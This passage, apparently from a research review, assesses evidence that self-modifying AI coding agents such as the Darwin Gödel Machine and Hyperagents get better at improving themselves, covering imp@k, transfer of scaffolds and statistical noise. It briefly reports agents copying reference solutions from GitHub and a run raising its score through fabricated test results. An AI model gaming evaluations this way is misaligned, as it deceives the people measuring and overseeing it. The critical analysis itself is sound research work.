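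Rewriting code seems to require a more capable model. According to *Dalek*, the Self-Taught Optimizer improved with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. The two results are compatible if an improver needs a certain level of ability, beyond which solving more tasks adds little to its skill as an improver. That level would be low for writing advice and higher for changing an agent's code. In that case, the coupling between coding ability and self-improvement could be strong early in a run, while the agent still lacks basic tools, and weaken once it has them.

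## Direct measurements of the ability to improve

Ablations compare whole runs, so they give only indirect evidence of how good the agents became at writing modifications. Zhang and colleagues measured this skill directly in *Hyperagents*. They took the improver (the part of an agent that writes modifications) from a finished run, froze it, and measured how much it could raise a weak agent's score in a field new to the improver. Improvers from finished runs typically raised the score by about 60 points in 50 iterations, while the improver that every run starts with usually didn't raise it at all.

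This is the best evidence so far that a self-improving system can get better at improving. However, much of the 60 points probably came from fixing a single fault in how the answers were formatted.

### One program that solves tasks and edits itself

DGM-Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has no fixed diagnosis step. Each agent in its archive is a hyperagent, a single Python program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can rewrite the task agent or itself. For example, it can add a record of past scores to its own instructions, and its descendants will then consult the record before choosing a change.

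The first hyperagent is simple. Its task agent sends the task to the base model in one call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. The editor can display a range of lines and replace a single passage, two abilities that the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent had to build for itself.

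The base model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, except in a side experiment where the researchers let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents came up with versions of a textbook method that gives a bonus to less explored options. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the evolved rules and 0.532 with the hand-built rule, though these differences could be due to chance.

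The main experiment covered two fields at once. The agent predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers, and it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns. The table shows median scores on held-out test tasks after five runs of 100 iterations each.

| Version | Paper decisions (accuracy) | Robot rewards (score) |
|---|---|---|
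| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, diagnosis step customized by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, frozen meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 71.0% | 0.372 |

The full system did at least as well as the hand-customized one, so an editable meta agent can replace this kind of customization. Freezing the meta agent reduced performance far more here than freezing the modifier did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But during the search, an agent that failed a short first test in either field received zeros on the remaining tasks in both, so one persistent fault could limit progress throughout the run.

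### How imp@k works

To compare improvers directly, Zhang and colleagues introduced imp@k, short for "improvement at k". The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a meta agent M, a starting task agent A and a field.
2. Freeze M and let it produce k new agents by modifying A and A's descendants. The archive works as usual, but M writes every modification.
3. Select the agent with the highest score on a set of validation tasks.
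4. Compare the selected agent with A on separate test tasks.

imp@k = test score of the selected agent − test score of A

Suppose A scores 20% on the test tasks and M produces three agents. They score 25%, 40% and 35% on the validation tasks, and 30%, 38% and 41% on the test tasks. The second agent has the highest validation score, so imp@3 is 18 points, even though the third would have given 21. Selecting the agent on separate tasks prevents a lucky test result from inflating the figure.

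M is frozen, so it can't improve during the measurement. If two meta agents start from the same A, the difference between their imp@k values can show whether one is better at improving agents. Their search budgets must also match, as Liu and colleagues note, but Zhang and colleagues matched only the number of iterations, not the computing used. An evolved meta agent can use more computing by making more model calls per modification, up to a time limit.

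The imp@k value also depends on the starting agent A, the search rules and k. If the starting agent has an obvious fault, any competent improver can make an easy gain, so an imp@k of 60 points in one field can't be compared with 10 points in another. This dependence also limits the use of imp@k as an input to models of growth.

### The results on mathematics grading

The researchers chose a test field that none of the earlier runs had used. The agent receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It must label the proposed solution incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and its score is the share of its labels that match those of human experts. Training, validation and testing used 100 tasks each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications, and OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading.

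One hyperagent came from each of the five runs on papers and robots. The researchers selected the agents whose descendants had improved on them most, with a discount for gains that took many generations:

growth score = average over all descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^(generations between them)

For example, if an agent scores 40%, its two children score 50% and 40%, and its grandchild scores 60%, the agent's growth score is (10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.36) / 3 = 4.4 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's pooled score would also credit an agent for a high score that its descendants merely inherit, whereas the growth score subtracts the agent's own score. The growth score used no results from mathematics grading.

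All starting agents had a median test score of 0%. The table gives the median imp@50 over five runs.

| Source of the meta agent | Who decides what to change | imp@50 (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | Fixed diagnosis step | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Initial agent | Meta agent | 0.0 | 0.0 to 13.0 |
| Customized Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed diagnosis step | 0.0 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
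| Hyperagents | Meta agent | 63.0 | 54.0 to 63.0 |

The customized Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 59% on paper decisions, yet its meta agents achieved nothing in the new field. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its earlier gains depended on the human customization. That is plausible, but the last two rows also differ in how much freedom the meta agents had. Those from the customized system had to follow a fixed diagnosis step, while the hyperagents chose their own changes. The experiment did not test the customized system's meta agents with the same freedom.

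### Separating the meta agent from the task agent

A transferred hyperagent brings its evolved task agent with it, and that task agent might be easier to adapt to grading. To check this, the researchers reset one part of each hyperagent to its initial version and repeated the test.

| Transferred part | Gain in each of the five runs (points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
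| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. In the first and third rows, the early and later improvers work on the same task agent for the same number of iterations, but the median gain is 62 points higher for the later ones. The worst later improver gained 55 points, compared with 13 for the best early one. This meets the test for a better improver, except that the amount of computing was not matched.

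He suggests that an evolved modifier may also beat a frozen one partly because it adapts as the code changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run with the first agent frozen as the modifier, the share of attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half to 23% in the second. The first agent apparently had more trouble editing its descendants as their code changed. This is unlikely to explain the result on mathematics grading, where both kinds of meta agent started with the same simple task agent.

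The evolved meta agents built tools for studying their own results. One tool recorded every agent's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept written notes, including that the agent from generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that accuracy had fallen to 52% in generation 66 because that agent accepted 94% of the papers. The next modification therefore added explicit grounds for rejection. Other edits added a warning when nearly all predictions were the same, or called for bolder changes early in a run and safer ones near the end.

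No one had asked for these tools, and they could be useful in any field. But the researchers didn't remove them one at a time, so we don't know which of them produced the gain.

### How much of the gain came from the answer format

The starting agent scored 0% on both mathematics grading and paper decisions because its answers weren't in the required format. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and acknowledge that part of the early improvement was learning the interface.

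A rough calculation suggests that this part is large. At one point in the work on paper decisions, an agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right about 49% of them. An agent with the right format and no judgment can therefore score about 49%, which leaves only 22 of the 71 points for better judgment. In mathematics grading, according to one evolved grader's instructions, about 35% of solutions are correct and another 35% are incorrect. If so, labeling every solution correct would score about 35%. The remaining 28 of the 63 points require judgment, but o4-mini might earn many of them with any plain prompt that specifies the format. The study doesn't report such a control.

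The individual runs fit this explanation. Of the 20 runs in the table above, nine gained 19 points or less and eleven gained 54 or more, with none in between, as we would expect if a run stays near zero until it fixes the format and then jumps. The search helps little before that point, because an agent that gets none of its first 10 tasks right isn't tested further, so it scores the same however close it was to being correct.

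Finding such a fault in the test results takes skill, and all ten runs with a transferred meta agent made the jump. But the fault needs fixing only once. The meta agents had also come from runs that began their work on paper decisions with the same fault, so they may have carried over that specific lesson along with more general skills.

In a controlled experiment by He, an improver's gains depended heavily on what was wrong with the starting agent. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after seeing one of its failures. When the instructions contained planted errors, the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average. When the instructions were sound, the revisions lowered it by 19.0 points, even though they often fixed the failure the model had seen.

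A more demanding test would start with an agent that already answers in the right format. Zhang and colleagues ran one such experiment, with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, as the initial task agent. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, the test score rose from 67.0% to 70.0%. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, it rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The evolved grader recognized 43 almost correct solutions instead of 13, and 72 partial ones instead of 47, but it missed more fully correct ones.

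Improving on a specialist design is notable, but the gain was 3 or 4 points instead of 63. The initial meta agent wasn't tested on improving ProofAutoGrader, so the experiment can't show that the transferred meta agent was a better improver in this harder case.

### Whether gains add up across runs

For improvement to compound, the benefit of one run would have to carry over into the next and keep growing there. To test this, the researchers unfroze the meta agents and ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. Runs that began with hyperagents transferred from earlier runs reached a median of 64.0%, compared with 61.0% for runs that began with the initial agent. The difference is three tasks out of 100 and is not statistically significant. The runs with transferred hyperagents improved faster at first, but the others had nearly caught up by the end.

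The frozen meta agents reached 63.0% after 50 iterations. When the same hyperagents could keep improving their meta agents and ran for four times as many iterations, they reached a median of 64.0%. These results don't suggest acceleration, but both figures are close to ProofAutoGrader's 67.0%, so the task or the base model may have left little room for further gains.

Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation never change. They acknowledge that these and other fixed parts "constrain truly unbounded progress." They write in the abstract that improvements to the meta agent "accumulate across runs", but in discussing the experiment they claim only that such gains "can potentially accumulate", which fits the evidence better. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly concludes that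 systems can "in limited settings, improve how they produce subsequent updates", but that no study has established reliable acceleration.

### No advantage in coding

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues used the same base models as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run and also ran 80 iterations, so the results can be compared fairly directly.

| System | 50 tasks used in the run | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
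| Darwin Gödel Machine, one run | 14.0% to 38.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Hyperagents, median of five runs | 14.0% to 34.0% | 8.4% to 26.7% |

The hyperagents ended slightly lower on both measures, though they gained slightly more on the full benchmark, 18.3 points compared with 16.5. They did this without o1 or its coding-specific prompt, so they had automated a step that people previously designed. But if an editable improver's own improvements compound, it should eventually pull ahead of one with a fixed diagnosis step, and the hyperagents had not done so after 80 iterations. Perhaps the hand-written prompt gave the older system a head start that the hyperagents needed most of the run to make up.

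*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the Polyglot setup of both systems accidentally left reference solutions within the agents' reach, which could have inflated these scores, although the older models in the published runs may not have used the solutions. It also reports that three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken modifications when they ran Hyperagents. This is further evidence that self-modification requires a capable base model.

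### Improvers that could change but didn't

An agent that can rewrite its improver doesn't necessarily do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) ran Hyperagents on six games and classified the changes that remained at the end. The agents could edit the whole program, but none of the 345 remaining changes affected the improver. The score on new tasks in Combat, one of the games, still rose from 0.597 to 1.433.

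In a follow-up on Combat, the researchers applied the method to an existing scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. With three different models, between 21% and 45% of the remaining changes were now to the improver. The original scaffold scored 0.751. With DeepSeek's model, it reached 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with an editable one, so the fixed improver achieved 79% of the editable one's gain. The comparison covers only one game, and Xu and colleagues call it exploratory.

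Editing the improver more didn't reliably improve results. Of the three versions, the one with Claude Opus 5.5 devoted the largest share of its changes to the improver and had the lowest score, 0.941. The earlier Hyperagents run, which didn't edit its improver, scored higher than all three, though it started from a different scaffold.

*MetaShare* (2026) identifies a possible obstacle to compounding in Hyperagents, which passes an agent and its score from one attempt to the next. An agent may keep notes on failed changes, but only its descendants inherit them, so a meta agent on another branch can repeat the same mistake. The paper proposes a shared record that describes each tested change in a sentence and lists whether it raised or lowered the score.

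*Agent Plasticity* (2026) measures improvement against its cost, which imp@k leaves out. Agents turn their experience into reusable material for later copies of themselves, and the researchers plot scores on new tasks against the total cost of learning. Leading agents differ widely in how much they gain for a given cost. Weaker learners often fail to reuse relevant material, while stronger ones reuse it but sometimes still fail.

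This measures how efficiently an agent learns, but not whether learning makes it learn more efficiently. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on successive generations, with the same starting agent and budget. Hyperagents provides two points in such a series, for the initial meta agent and for the meta agents from a single round of earlier runs. Researchers would need at least a third point to see whether gains in the ability to improve grow or shrink.

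## Tests of evolved agents on other models and tasks

A run scores its agents with one base model on one set of tasks, so a higher score may reflect general skill or a close fit to that model and those tasks. To check, researchers freeze the evolved scaffold, change the model or the tasks, and compare it with the starting scaffold under the new conditions. These experiments test the ability to solve tasks, rather than the ability to improve that the previous section tested with transferred meta agents. They are still relevant to compounding because later improvements cannot build on one that the next model makes unnecessary.

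### The Darwin Gödel Machine with other models

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with new base models and tested each agent on the other benchmark. The table compares these tests with the original runs. For the benchmark swaps, the starting scores indicate which base model the researchers used.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Base model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain (points) |
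|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original run) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (original run) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
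| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The evolved scaffold improved every model's performance on SWE-bench, but by very different amounts. Compared with the older Claude model's gain during the run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was larger and o3-mini's was a third as large. These tests ran different models on the same 200 tasks used in the run.

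A weak starting scaffold explains much of the largest gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, scored a point lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with that scaffold, so the scaffold was probably limiting it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists a score of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of Python. Measured against that score, about 34 of the 40.5 points came from catching up with a simple known design and about 7 from improving on it. This split is rough because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks.

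With the evolved scaffold, each Claude model solved only about three more of the 225 Polyglot tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both models already did better with the starting scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold would have gained 17.8 points, slightly more than the entire run gained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, and Sakana AI calls them "broadly transferable." The SWE-bench results support that claim much better than the Polyglot results do.

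### Changing the benchmark

Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent from the SWE-bench run gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, 89% of the gain from the Polyglot run. The agent from the Polyglot run gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, 15% of the gain from the SWE-bench run. Neither run used the other benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues take both gains as evidence of general skill.

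The Polyglot agent may have adapted to its model more than to its benchmark. It gained 16.5 points with o3-mini but at most 4.5 on any benchmark with a Claude model. Running it on SWE-bench with o3-mini would test this explanation.

Changing the programming language made less difference. In another experiment, an agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did nearly as well in the other five languages as one evolved on all six.

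The Huxley-Gödel Machine offers a cleaner test, with the same model and new tasks of a similar kind. Wang, Piękos and colleagues took the best agent from their run on all of SWE-bench Verified and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that the two benchmarks share. With GPT-5 mini, the score on the other 207 tasks rose from 34.8% (72 tasks) to 40.1% (83 tasks). This 5.3-point gain is about two thirds of the 8.2-point gain on the tasks used in the run. SWE-agent, a leading human-built agent, solved 82 of the same 207 tasks with the same model. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5, the evolved agent's score rose by another 8.7 points, a larger gain than 8,000 evaluations of self-improvement had produced.

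Liu, Liu and colleagues tested agents from both the Huxley and the Mendel Gödel Machine. In the first two rows of the table, the agents evolved on Polyglot and then attempted SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains repairs in several programming languages. In the last two, they evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and then attempted the same tasks with new models. All the evolution runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

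| Test | Base model in the test | Starting agent | Huxley agent | Mendel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The Huxley agent gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but almost none of that gain carried over to the other benchmarks. If the SWE-bench Pro test used 60 tasks, the usual number in this study, the agent went from solving 10 tasks to solving 8, which may be chance. The Mendel agent gained 42.4 points on Polyglot, and 10.0 and 13.3 points on the other benchmarks. Both systems started from the same agent and had the same budget, so a larger gain in a run doesn't have to mean that the agent is more narrowly fitted to the benchmark it evolved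 on.

Both evolved scaffolds were developed with Qwen, but they helped the DeepSeek models more. Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the DeepSeek models had started unusually low. With the starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both scored well below Qwen, which suggests that this scaffold suited them badly. Liu, Liu and colleagues caution that the size of these effects is uncertain because the task sets were small and there were few independent runs.

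Scaffolds evolved with newer methods also transfer to some extent. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised the scores of five other models by 2.3 to 10.1 points on the same command-line tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) changed both the model and the tasks. A scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain of 3.4 points, compared with 8 points on the tasks used in the evolution run.

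### How a transferred scaffold can lower a score

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, derive a simple formula for the effect of a new scaffold. Let p be the success rate with the old scaffold, r the share of its failures that the new scaffold turns into successes, and q the share of its successes that the new scaffold turns into failures. Then

change in score = (1 − p) × r − p × q

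Suppose a new scaffold fixes 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes.

| Old score | Points gained from fixes | Points lost to breakage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.0 | 2.0 | +22.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 5.0 | +10.0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 9.0 | −6.0 |

The same scaffold can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one. In practice, r and q will also change with the model, but a strong agent always has more solved tasks to break and fewer failed tasks to fix. This is one reason careless edits do less harm in a run that starts at 20% than in one that starts at 75%.

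Xia and colleagues observed such a loss with an existing method called Meta-Harness, which rewrites a scaffold based on earlier versions, their scores and their logs. They evolved a scaffold on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested it on DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 programming tasks, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash throughout. Evolution raised the score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks but lowered it on DeepSWE from 73.2% to 69.0%. Newly solved DeepSWE tasks added 12.7 points, and newly failed ones subtracted 16.8.

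Their own method, TransHarness, compares a success and a failure on the same task and turns the difference into advice that appears only in certain situations. It rejects advice that would apply almost everywhere or that depends on the solution to the source task. On DeepSWE, it gained about as much from fixes as Meta-Harness (13.0 points) but lost only 9.7, so the score rose to 76.4%. When it learned from fewer source tasks, it lowered the score by 3.2 points with 25 tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but raised it by 1.2 with 75. Archive-based runs often use about 60 tasks, though they make a different kind of edit.

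Meta-Harness transferred badly in *Harmony Harness* (2026) too. Scaffolds it evolved on either of two secure-coding benchmarks lowered the score on the other, from 42.9 to 39.3 and from 46.7 to 36.7. The paper's own method stores general changes separately from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. It raised the same two scores to 57.1 and 70.0.

A scaffold can also fail to transfer to other tasks in the same benchmark. Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the 34 test tasks, the average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

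### Scaffold gains compared with model gains

Agents using newer models have scored well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final result on SWE-bench Verified. According to the survey, the mini-SWE-agent scaffold scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), four models using the same scaffold averaged 89% on a small sample of the benchmark's tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent reached only 59.5%, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

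Scores on successor benchmarks are also approaching the maximum. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, keeping 642 tasks. Five models from 2026 solved between 87.2% and 97.5% of them with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. DeepSWE leaves more room for improvement, since GPT-6 Astra scores 74.0% on it with a similarly light scaffold.

The choice of scaffold now tends to make less difference. The table shows the worst and best scores that one model, or two closely related models, got with different human-built scaffolds. The last column gives the difference in log-odds.

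| Base model | Benchmark | Scaffolds compared | Worst | Best | Difference (points) | Difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
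| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.57 |

The differences have clearly shrunk in percentage points, but the trend is much weaker in log-odds, and some of that weaker trend may come from comparing three scaffolds instead of six. So the shrinkage is partly real and partly a result of benchmarks becoming too easy.

The model usually matters more than the scaffold, including in studies that compare both directly. Dan and colleagues found that the choice among three models explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, while the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from chance and differences between tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), which tests whether agents can make software run faster, reports a gap of 12.7 points between the best and worst of three models. The gap between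 scaffolds was at most 3.3 points and not statistically significant.

Evolved scaffolds follow the same pattern, and the comparison again depends on how gains are measured. In *HarnessX* (2026), automatic evolution on 55 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B from 23.6% to 41.8%, GPT-5.4 from 45.5% to 63.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 76.4% to 87.3%. The strongest agent gained the fewest points but eliminated the largest share of its failures, 46% compared with 24% for the weakest. *HarnessX* measured these gains on the tasks used in the search, with two attempts per task, so they may overstate the effect on other tasks.

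*Agentic Harness Engineering* suggests that strong models gain less from an evolved scaffold because they can infer from the prompt the coordination that the scaffold builds into tools and memory. If so, scaffold gains and model gains overlap, and a forecaster who added the gain from a self-improvement run to the trend in model progress would count some of the progress twice. *Harness Engineering* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that, for a given model and set of tasks, success rises more and more slowly as scaffolds become more complex.

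Better scaffolds can still help strong models when tasks are long or unfamiliar. *SWE Atlas* (2026), whose tasks require a lot of exploration before any editing, found notable improvements when models used their developers' own scaffolds instead of mini-SWE-agent. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the gains that Wang, Zhu and colleagues found were larger for the stronger model, at 34 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 for GPT-5.6 Terra. ELITE also improved on mini-SWE-agent, even with Claude Opus 5.5. As models improve, work on scaffolds may therefore remain useful, but for harder tasks.

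### Hidden tests, memorized solutions and faulty tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores may partly reflect information about the hidden tests. o1 saw these tests when diagnosing failures, and the tasks they belonged to counted toward the scores of later agents, so its proposals could have carried information about the tests into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues reply that they checked manually and found no solutions tailored to particular tests, and that the improvements often carry over to other tasks and models.

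The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot supports this reply. So does Rong He's finding that, in the recorded cases, no child agent solved the task that prompted its modification. If o1 had been passing on solutions, some should have. o1 could still have leaked information more subtly, by learning what this benchmark's tests generally reward and proposing features to match. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agents had no access to hidden tests or their results during evolution.

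Agents can also find existing solutions while they work. On an early version of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Their final procedure cuts off the internet, removes the later history of each project and checks every solution in a fresh copy of the code. The experiment with fabricated test results showed that a run can raise its measured score without solving the problem, and a search that selects for scores would favor any edit that made copying easier unless the evaluation prevented it.

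Blocking internet access doesn't remove what a model memorized in training. Zhang and colleagues consider SWE-bench likely to be in the training data of language models and Polyglot less so. Since memorization mainly distorts comparisons between models, the large gains from newer models may partly reflect memorization. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent tasks. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini it scored 27.0%, the highest on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time but far below the 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The model and task difficulty also changed, so the difference doesn't measure memorization.

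Faulty tasks limit both kinds of comparison. SWE-bench Verified has the flaws described earlier, and Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) in its successor, SWE-bench Pro. In one task, the hidden test required an application to appear as "Sample," while the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app." No agent they had tested solved it until they corrected the instructions, and then all five did. An agent that evolves on such tasks can gain points by learning to guess unstated test requirements, a skill of little use on another benchmark or in real work.

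## What can be concluded from few, short and noisy runs

Even when none of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, a score based on only 60 of them is imprecise. Repeating the run would also produce a different final score, because the base model would propose different edits. Most published curves come from a single run scored on a few dozen tasks. Chance can't explain their largest rises, but it could explain many of the smaller differences between systems, and the shape of the curves remains largely uncertain.

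### How far a score can be off

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, meaning the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For an agent with a true success rate p that attempts n tasks,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a score is 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks, 3.5 on 200 and 2.2 on 500. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an agent that solves 30 of 60 tasks could have a true success rate from about 37% to 63%.

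When two agents are compared, both errors count:

standard error of the gap = √(first error² + second error²)

The table applies this to gaps from earlier sections. A gap of less than two standard errors is hard to distinguish from luck.

| Comparison | Tasks | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley over Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 60 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
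| Mendel over Huxley Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 60 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine over its frozen-modifier version, Polyglot | 50 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine over its frozen-modifier version, SWE-bench | 200 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Mendel over Huxley Gödel Machine, Polyglot | about 60 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, best over starting agent, full Polyglot | 225 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
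| Darwin Gödel Machine, best over starting agent, SWE-bench | 200 and 60 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

The last row cautiously assumes that the starting agent attempted only 60 tasks.

These calculations treat the two agents as if they had attempted different tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set helps both, so the comparison is usually more precise. The smallest gaps remain inconclusive even so. The Mendel agent's lead over the Huxley agent on SWE-bench, 78.3% to 73.3%, is three tasks. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the Mendel agent solved everything the Huxley agent solved and three more. Even then, if two equally good agents differed on three tasks, the same agent would solve all three one time in four.

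The same reasoning applies to single edits. A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run changed the result on about 13 of 58 tasks. If each change were equally likely to be a fix or a break, the measured effects of edits would have a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, compared with the 7.2 that Rong He found. Chance could therefore account for about three quarters of the variance in measured effects, so a system that uses these scores to choose parents will often choose agents that were lucky rather than better.

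### Choosing the highest of many scores

The reported result of a run is its best agent's score, which tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose that 41 agents, about the number of working children in the SWE-bench run, all had a true score of 40% and each attempted 60 tasks. Their measured scores would have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of 41 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.17 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent would score about 54% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

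That is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because it assumes that two agents' results on the same task are unrelated. If they were, any two of the 41 agents would disagree on about 28 of 58 tasks. Parents and children disagreed on 13, because some tasks are easy for almost every agent and others are too hard. With that amount of disagreement, the best of 41 equal agents would score about 50%. Distant relatives presumably disagree more than parents and children, so the expected inflation is between 10 and 14 points.

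Zhang and colleagues knew about the noise and set the 40% threshold for their 200-task test based on what they saw in preliminary runs. The larger test removes most of the inflation. An agent with a true score of 40% that got a lucky 54% on the first 60 tasks should average 40% on the 140 new ones, or 44% overall. Scoring it on only the 140 new tasks would have removed this bias completely. Some bias returns if several agents take the larger test and only the best score counts. If the top five of the 41 took it, the best would score about 47%.

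Noise and picking the best score do not come close to explaining a rise from 20% to 50%. If every agent's true score had stayed at 20%, the best of 41 would have scored about 31% on 60 tasks and about 23% after the larger test. The evolved agent was much better than the first one, though its true score on similar tasks may be a few points below 50%.

Selection alone could also explain why the best Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the run but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. If 41 agents all had a true score of 29%, the best of them would be expected to score about 43% on 50 tasks, which is more than the 38% observed. The gap could therefore arise even if the agent's edits didn't suit those 50 tasks in particular.

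Liu and colleagues report that a small open-weight model scored 93.3% on Polyglot with their evolved scaffold, above GPT-5. This comparison also needs care, because the 93.3% is a selected agent's score on 60 tasks, while the other models' scores come from all 225. Solving 56 of 60 tasks is compatible with a true success rate between about 84% and 97%, before allowing for selection. The scaffold itself has better support, since it scored 96.9% on the full benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But that is a much stronger model, so the result doesn't settle how the small one compares with GPT-5.

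### Variation between runs

Testing an agent on more tasks makes its score more precise but doesn't show what another run would have produced. A useful edit may appear at iteration 10 in one run and never in the next, and early edits determine which later ones are possible.

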